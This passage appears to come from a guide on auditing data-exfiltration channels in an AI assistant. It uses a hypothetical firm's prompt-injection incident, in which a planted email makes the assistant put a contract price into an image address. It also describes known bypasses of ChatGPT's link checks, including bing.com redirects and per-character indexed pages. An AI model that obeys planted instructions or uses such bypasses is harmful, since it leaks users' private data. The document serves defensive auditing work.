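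Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest version takes the number of channels found so far and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k reviewers found. In Fernhill's case, nine channels are on only one list, so the estimate is 21 + 9/2 = 25.5. That is more cautious than 22.5 but still too low for the imaginary system with 30 channels, and no formula can account for channels that neither reviewer could have seen.

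A firm can therefore use a high estimate as a reason to keep looking, but shouldn't use a low one as a reason to stop. The nine channels that only one reviewer listed may be more useful than the estimate. If the second reviewer missed six of them because they appear only in network traffic, that reviewer should look at the traffic next.

### Refusing whatever isn't on the list

Under default refusal, a system blocks everything that its owners haven't explicitly permitted. A firewall that permits only listed destinations will therefore block one that no reviewer has thought of, while a firewall that only blocks a list of bad destinations will leave it open.

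For example, Fernhill's developers might install a new version of a software library that sends usage statistics to the company that wrote it. If the inventory doesn't list this channel and the firewall refuses connections by default, the firewall drops the request, and the developers learn about the channel from an error message.

Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but rejected this as impractical. His next rule lets the program call others if each is trusted or also confined. Fernhill needs to call its calendar service, which the firm trusts but whose functions include emailing outsiders. Even when calls are refused by default, the reviewer still has to examine permitted services like this one by one.

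### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to cached pages, is a commercial example of restriction. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. A cached page may still contain a planted instruction, but the website's owner doesn't receive ChatGPT's request.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, describes these effects:

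| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users can't approve network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though uploaded files still work |
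| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Browsing follows default refusal, because no live request may leave. The product as a whole follows it less closely, because OpenAI has turned off a list of features and left others running. This may be one reason OpenAI warns about unforeseen combinations of features.

Connected apps account for much of the remaining risk. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something there, when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to permit. OpenAI advises them as follows:

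- Don't enable any action in an untrusted app. Don't enable write actions in a trusted app either, if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- Use caution with read actions in trusted apps, which can supply the private data for an attack, and with searches of a prebuilt index.
- Enable write actions whose results few people can see only if all of those people are trustworthy. OpenAI considers these riskier than reading.

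An auditor should check OpenAI's current wording, because it has changed. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that searches of data already synced to OpenAI triggered no live network requests. On its current page, OpenAI states only that indexed sources can reduce some outbound requests. An auditor who had used the June wording to rule out a transfer would now need better evidence.

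Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can fetch live pages, but OpenAI restricts which addresses it may fetch automatically. OpenAI checks the exact address rather than relying on a list of trusted sites, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere and frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

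A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address, OpenAI looks it up in that record. If the address is there, it existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's data, so ChatGPT may load it. If not, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning. An address ending in Fernhill's contract price would fail the check, because the crawler is very unlikely to have seen it.

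OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT generated links*, is consistent with this account. It adds that if a website has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link they open to that site. The user then makes the final decision, but may not recognise the data in a long address.

As with Anthropic's web fetch tool, an attacker can still leak data through which permitted addresses the assistant visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes using one indexed page for each letter and digit. Anyone with a large blog probably already has 36 such pages. The article suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out a price with a repeated digit, though an attacker could prepare several pages for each digit.

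### What restriction leaves open in Fernhill

Fernhill's developers can apply similar restrictions. They have already blocked embedded pages and made outside links unclickable. They can also remove external images from replies, take the error-reporting company off the page's list of permitted hosts, and replace live web requests with searches of cached pages. The rendered reply and web requests would then no longer reach outsiders.

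Outsiders can still plant instructions in three sources, since a cached page may contain one, and four sources still hold private data. Only invitations can carry data out, so of the original 36 combinations,

3 × 4 × 1 = 12

remain.

Under these restrictions, the clerk can no longer ask Fernhill for today's price on a supplier's website or see a picture of a pump from the supplier's online catalogue. If that makes Fernhill too inconvenient, employees may paste the same contracts into another assistant that the firm doesn't control. OpenAI's head of security, whom Willison quotes, recommends Lockdown Mode only for people at elevated risk, for whom he considers it worthwhile to lose some functions.

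Invitations would be the hardest channel to close without losing the function. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that a system could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce efficiency unreasonably. Closing the legitimate channels in an assistant would also make it much less useful, because people use it to write free text to others.

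Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the program puts into a channel, and called this masking. For Fernhill, the clerk would choose the invitation's guest, time and wording, and Fernhill would only send it. That is secure, but it would save the clerk little work compared with using the calendar directly.

An easier option is to limit how much the channel can carry. Lampson observed that a sufficiently restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. Fernhill's developers could restrict invitations in the same way. The clerk would pick the guest, and Fernhill would choose one of 160 half-hour start times, one of three lengths and one of five fixed titles, but could not add a description. That gives 160 × 3 × 5 = 2,400 possible invitations, or about 11 bits each.

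A contract page of 3,000 characters would take more than 500 invitations to send, even compressed to two bits per character. But two invitations could still carry a six-digit price, so protecting short secrets requires a further limit, such as a daily maximum number of invitations or the clerk's approval of each invitation's time.

Metere proposes a general version of this limit. The software gives each destination an allowance of hidden data that refills at a fixed rate, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance is used up. Metere doesn't aim to reduce leakage to zero, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

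Metere tested the software with fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound. The software eliminated all of them except variation in the average brightness of images, which it could limit but not eliminate without ruining the pictures. The tests are good evidence about those fifteen methods, but like any other inventory, they cover only what someone thought to include.

### When the enforcing component fails

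Refusing transfers by default makes the review easier because reviewers can focus on the component that refuses them. Metere applies three long-standing requirements from computer security to this component: every transfer must pass through it, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse.

Components in real systems have let through things they should have blocked. Tenable (2025) got past an earlier version of ChatGPT's address check by using `bing.com` links that redirect to sites Bing has indexed. The check accepted the Bing address, and ChatGPT displayed the linked image.

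A component may also let data through when something it depends on stops working. One stage of Metere's software uses a language model to rephrase each message and destroy hidden patterns. If that model is unavailable, the stage passes on the original text. Metere chose this so that an outage wouldn't stop all messages, but a reviewer should record this behavior because an attacker might be able to cause the outage.

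More often, data bypasses the component. Embrace The Red reports that ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone once lacked the address check, and warns that developers may not know to use it in new features. Lockdown Mode similarly doesn't cover Codex, and users of personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

An auditor might cause a bypass just by opening a log, as with Fernhill's diagnostic log viewer. PromptArmor reported that the web page where OpenAI's customers read their API logs displayed Markdown images, even if the customer's assistant blocked them. Fernhill's developers should test how their provider's log page currently handles these images before using it to investigate an attack.

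### Completeness within a declared boundary

Nobody can show that an inventory includes every way in which a system could conceivably signal to an outsider. A reviewer can support a narrower claim by stating where the boundary of the system lies and showing three things:

- Everything that crosses the boundary passes through a component that refuses whatever isn't on its list.
- The reviewer has examined every entry on that list, including what each permitted service can send onwards.
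- The reviewer has tested the component, and has named the channels that it doesn't control.

Such an inventory is complete in the sense that anything missing from it gets refused. For Fernhill, the reviewer could write:

This inventory covers Fernhill's web page and application server as deployed on 12 October. The firewall and the page's rules block every unlisted destination, and the firewall also blocks name lookups for unlisted hosts. We examined each permitted destination. The model provider receives the full input, and the calendar service can deliver about 11 bits per invitation to a supplier. We did not examine the provider's internal network, the phone app, or text that employees copy by hand. We also did not measure what an outsider could learn from the arrival times of invitations.

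The same approach works less well for sources. The function that assembles the model's input can reject any passage that doesn't come from a listed source, which would have blocked the staff directory until someone added it to the list. But it can't identify who wrote the passage, as the exported complaints showed. The reviewer can therefore claim to have a complete list of the systems Fernhill reads, but not of the people who can write to them.

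Readers should check what an inventory excludes before relying on a claim that it is complete, because almost any inventory is complete within a narrow enough boundary. A vendor that counts only its calls to the model API can truthfully claim to have listed every channel within that boundary, even though it has left out the browser that loads images.

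## What can be established about past events

The inventory of 12 October describes what Fernhill can do under its new restrictions. Two days later, the mail administrator finds an email that an outsider sent to the purchasing clerk on 22 September. It contains an instruction to put Kelder's contract price in an image address. The firm now has to find out what Fernhill read and sent in the weeks before the restrictions.

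An architecture reviewer can list the routes that were open in September, but nobody can tell from the code whether Kelder's price left through one of them, which is what Kelder will ask. Critics of architecture review consider this its worst weakness.

The eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002) requires US financial businesses such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders to presume that anyone who gained unauthorised access to unencrypted customer information also acquired it. A business can rebut this with reliable evidence that there "has not been, or could not reasonably have been" an acquisition. A complete log can support the claim that none happened, and an enforced restriction can support the claim that none could reasonably have happened. These rules don't apply to Fernhill, an engineering firm, but its investigator needs the same two kinds of evidence.

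### Records in other systems

Fernhill's API log for September contains times and token counts but no text, and nobody saved the assembled inputs. The investigator therefore checks records from the other systems Fernhill used, starting with those that will expire first. For example, a 30-day log will lose its entries for 22 September on 22 October.

Google keeps most log events from its workplace products, including Drive, Gmail, Gemini and the Chrome browser, for six months. Its email log search covers only the past 30 days, and administrators can't change these periods. Under its Premium auditing plan, Microsoft keeps records from its mail, document and identity services for one year. It keeps most other records for 180 days by default, and customers can set policies that retain logs for up to ten years.

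| Record | What it can prove | How it can mislead | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document access log | An account opened a file at a certain time | An assistant that searches a prebuilt index can use a file without opening it | Six months to a year |
| Mail access log | An account fetched a message | The server may combine or omit repeated reads | Six months to a year |
| Index versions | The text that a search could have returned | Today's index includes later edits and lacks deleted files | As long as the firm keeps old copies, and many firms keep only the current one |
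| Permission history | The files that an account could open on a certain date | Changes to a group's members may be in a different log | Six months to a year |
| Tool provider's records | The invitation or message as the service sent it | Someone may have edited or deleted it since | Each provider decides, with six months for Google's calendar log |
| Proxy log | A device contacted a host, and the full address if the proxy decrypts traffic | It misses devices on other networks | The firm decides, often weeks or months |
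| Name-lookup log | A device looked up a host's network address | The device may never have connected, and a remembered answer hides later lookups | The firm decides, and some keep no such log |
| Browser history | Someone opened a page, for instance by clicking a link | It doesn't list the images on a page, and the user can clear it | About 90 days in Chrome |
| Saved conversation | The question and the text of the reply | It doesn't show whether the browser loaded an image | Until the user or a retention policy deletes it |

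The model provider may still have the text that Fernhill's API log lacks, depending on the interface and retention terms the firm chose. OpenAI stores conversations created through its Conversations interface until someone deletes them. For customers with Zero Data Retention, the provider may have no text to hand over. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention with a new OpenAI system that looks for abuse across several requests while preserving zero retention. OpenAI offers it to eligible enterprise and API customers but not on consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A firm that chooses zero retention for privacy will probably have less evidence after a leak, unless it keeps its own copy.

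Investigators should read saved conversations as plain text, because a program that displays Markdown could load the attacker's image again.

What an audit can establish also depends on which version of the data was saved. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI offers an append-only log and an interface that returns data as it stands at the time of the request. Only the log is designed to preserve events that users have since changed. Microsoft 365 Copilot conversations may survive in users' mailboxes, where Microsoft stores compliance copies, including in hidden folders, according to *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*.

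### What an access record proves

Suppose the firm's mail is in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft logs access to a message even if nothing indicates that anyone read it. An entry for the planted email would therefore prove that Fernhill's connector fetched it, but Fernhill's code could still have discarded it before calling the model.

The log can also contain fewer entries than there were reads. Exchange Online combines individual reads within two minutes into one record, which lists each message's identifier. It also omits repeated reads of the same message within an hour, unless a detail such as the network address or session differs. If the clerk asked five questions about Kelder between ten and eleven, the log might contain a single entry for the planted email.

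Desktop versions of Outlook download whole folders, and Exchange Online then logs only the folder. It does not log offline reads of the downloaded copy, so an assistant that searched that copy on the clerk's laptop could read the planted email every day without adding an entry. When an attacker has downloaded a folder, Microsoft tells investigators to assume that every message in it is compromised.

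The investigator also needs to know how the log worked at the time. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* warned that the company temporarily stopped logging individual reads for some very active mailboxes, fewer than 1% of the total. The current guide doesn't mention this limit, but someone investigating a 2024 incident would have to consider it.

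Some logs didn't exist until recently. Google (2024) introduced a log entry for each Drive file that Gemini, its AI assistant, accesses to answer a question. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced similar entries for email more than a year later, with a gradual rollout from late September 2025. Administrators got comprehensive logs for Gemini Notebook only in September 2026, according to Google's *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026). A customer who finds no Gemini entries for a mailbox in August 2025 therefore can't tell whether Gemini read it. Because the email rollout was gradual, the customer should look for the earliest such entry in its own account rather than rely on the announcement date.

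### Why rerunning the question doesn't recreate the retrieval

An investigator who lacks the original input may want to ask the clerk's question again. If Fernhill retrieves the planted email and the contract together, the investigator learns that this can happen in October. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence about September, because the mailbox, documents, permissions and memory notes may all have changed since.

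Even one new document can change the model's input, because Fernhill passes it only the top five documents. If the contract ranked fifth in September, a more relevant document saved since then would push it out.

OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older version of its file search tool, describes several other points where a rerun can diverge:

- The model decides whether to search at all.
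- The tool rewrites the user's question and may split it into several searches.
- With the ranker set to `auto`, the tool uses the latest ranking software available, so the order can change without any action by the developer.
- By default, a searchable store made from files attached to a conversation expires after seven days without use.

OpenAI scheduled the whole interface to shut down on 26 August 2026. After that, someone investigating a reply from July might have no system on which to reproduce it.

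If the developers saved the original search query and a copy of September's index, the investigator can do better by repeating only the search. This requires the same ranking software, the clerk's permissions on that day and the same limit on results. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, for example, returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. The investigator can then run September's assembly code on the results and compare the rebuilt input's token count with the one in the API log. A match supports the reconstruction, though different passages can have the same number of tokens.

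Microsoft includes the model's name and version in Copilot's audit records. An investigator can use these to check whether a rerun would use the same model, but not to determine what text a document contained in September.

### Token counts as indirect evidence

Retrieved text makes the input longer, so a token count can suggest that retrieval took place even if the text is gone. In March 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described an example in *Evals API*. The user was running evaluations (sets of test questions) on an assistant that could search more than 100 files. The field for search results was empty for every question, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1.

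The input had more than 10,000 tokens when the reply cited files, but about 3,000, roughly the length of the standing instructions, when the reply was that the model had no documentation. The user inferred that the longer inputs contained retrieved passages, but called this a "token count heuristic" rather than a direct observation.

This is one unconfirmed report. The inference is plausible because the citations agree with the counts, and because the extra 7,000 tokens would hold almost nine passages of 800 tokens, the default size in OpenAI's older guide. But an input can also grow for other reasons:

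- The conversation may include earlier questions and replies.
- The user may have pasted a long text or attached a file or image.
- The assistant may have added memory notes, web pages or results from other tools.
- Developers may have lengthened the standing instructions or registered more tools.
- A different model may divide the same text into more tokens.

To use this evidence for Fernhill, the investigator subtracts everything that other records can explain. Suppose the clerk asked about Kelder on 30 September and later deleted the conversation. The API log shows one model call with 9,400 input tokens. The instructions and tool descriptions deployed that day account for 3,100 tokens, the memory notes for 300 and the question for at most 100:

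9,400 − 3,100 − 300 − 100 = 5,900

At four characters per token, a contract page of 3,000 characters takes about 750 tokens, so the remaining 5,900 tokens could include seven such pages or consist entirely of long emails. The count therefore shows that Fernhill added a lot of text, but not whether that text included the contract.

A low count can be more informative. If only 100 tokens remained, the full contract page couldn't have been in the input, but the price alone could have been, because it needs only a few tokens.

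### Three findings about Fernhill

The investigator can now sort the possible transfers by the evidence for them.

On 24 September, the clerk asked Fernhill about the pumps from the office. The mail log shows that the connector fetched the planted email. The saved reply ends with an image address containing Kelder's contract price. The company proxy decrypts office traffic, and two seconds after the reply it recorded a successful request from the clerk's laptop for exactly that address. The price therefore reached the image-hosting service. The investigator doesn't know whether the attacker looked at the request.

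On 30 September, the clerk was working from home, and the mail log shows that Fernhill fetched the planted email again. The reply is gone, and home traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. The page's rules still allowed requests to the hosting service, so Fernhill could have sent the price again, or something else, without leaving an entry in any log the firm holds.

Fernhill could not have emailed the contract from the clerk's account, even if a planted instruction had told it to, because the connector had read-only access and the mail server would have refused. The reviewer confirmed that permission on 5 October. That check alone doesn't establish what the permission was in September, but the server's permission history shows no change between 22 September and 12 October.

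A live setting is the strongest design evidence, but it shows only how the system is configured on the day someone reads it. To establish how the system was configured in the preceding weeks, the investigator depends on change logs and deployment records.

### Bounds on the possible exposure

The investigator can't say what Fernhill sent on 30 September but can limit what it could have sent. Let T be the times when the planted instruction could have been in the model's input while a channel to outsiders was open. As before, P is the set of items that the clerk could open and C is the set that Fernhill's connectors and indexes covered, now with a subscript for the time. The exposed items E then satisfy

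E ⊆ ⋃ (Pₜ ∩ Cₜ), for all t in T

To find T, the investigator starts with all of the clerk's questions between 22 September and 12 October, about 280 at 20 per working day. The mail log has entries for the planted email on two occasions. Each entry may cover further reads within the hour, so T also includes any other questions the clerk asked in that hour. It includes later questions in the same conversation as well, and those in later conversations if a memory note contains the instruction.

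If the clerk asked nothing else in those hours, didn't continue either conversation, and has no such memory note, T contains two questions instead of 280. This reduction assumes that the mail log is complete apart from its known omissions. If the investigator can't support that assumption, all 280 questions stay in T.

Today's permissions would give the wrong bound on what the assistant could read on 30 September. The clerk can now search 45,000 documents, but 2,000 of them are tender files that a colleague shared on 2 October. Excluding those leaves 43,000 documents, plus the clerk's own mail and memory notes. The bound also excludes 300 files that the clerk lost access to on 28 September, because the index copied that change the same night. For 24 September, the investigator has to add those 300 files back.

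The channels also limit how much text Fernhill could have sent, because the model had to write anything that left in an image address, a web request or an invitation. The API log shows 240 output tokens for the question on 30 September, or about 960 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for the price and a few clauses, but not for the full 3,000-character contract page in plain text.

The limit would not hold if Fernhill had a tool for attaching files, because a model can name a file in a few tokens and the tool can then send the whole file. The limit also requires a log entry for every model call that the question triggered. The investigator would check both points in the code.

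### When a missing entry is evidence

The proxy log has no request to the hosting service on 30 September. This does not rule out that the clerk's browser loaded images from there, because the log would not have recorded those requests.

An incomplete log can still change how likely a transfer seems. Suppose the investigator doesn't know where the clerk was working that day, only that the clerk works from home two days in five. Before checking the proxy, the investigator considers an image load as likely as not. The proxy would record 60% of such loads, so after finding no entry, the probability of a load is

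(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

That is lower than 50%, but far too high to rule the possibility out. Once the investigator learns that the clerk was at home, the probability goes back to 50%.

A complete log can rule out a transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example of a ransomware attack on a hospital, reproduced by the legal information service DataGuidance. The hospital logged all data leaving its network, including outbound email, and the logs showed no outward flow during the attack. From these logs and data from other detection systems, the investigators concluded that the attacker had encrypted the data without taking it.

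If data could have left without passing a point that logged it, a missing log entry doesn't show that none left. Advocates of logging therefore need an architecture review to rule out unlogged paths before they can interpret a missing entry.

Even audit logs can be incomplete. Google warns that its logs may, in rare cases, miss an event. Copilot's audit records once omitted some of the files it had read, a fault that Microsoft has since fixed, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*.

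### Wording for the audit report

"We found no evidence that data left the firm" is a poor conclusion, because a firm with no logs could truthfully write it. Readers need to know whether the investigator examined a record that would have shown a transfer.

The statement "Fernhill could have exposed 43,000 documents" is also misleading on its own, because Kelder might conclude that an outsider has them all. The unrecorded reply could have contained at most about 960 characters. The report should state both limits.

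Each conclusion should cover a stated period and name its evidence. It should also say what remains uncertain and what new information would change it. For Fernhill, the investigator could write:

We investigated the purchasing clerk's use of Fernhill in a browser from 22 September, when the planted email arrived, to 12 October, when the developers closed the image route. We examined the mail and proxy logs, the saved conversations, token counts for the model calls, and the history of permissions and page rules. We did not examine the phone app.

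On 24 September, the clerk's laptop sent Kelder's contract price to an outside image-hosting service. The saved reply and the proxy log contain the same address. We do not know who read the price there.

On 30 September, Fernhill may have sent up to about 960 characters of text to an outsider. The text could have come from any of 43,000 documents, or from the clerk's mail or memory notes. The clerk was working from home, and none of our logs would have recorded the transfer. The hosting service's own log might show whether any text was sent, and we have asked for it.

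We can rule out that Fernhill sent email from the clerk's account. Fernhill had read-only access on the mail server, and the permission history shows no change during the period. We would withdraw this conclusion if that history proved incomplete.
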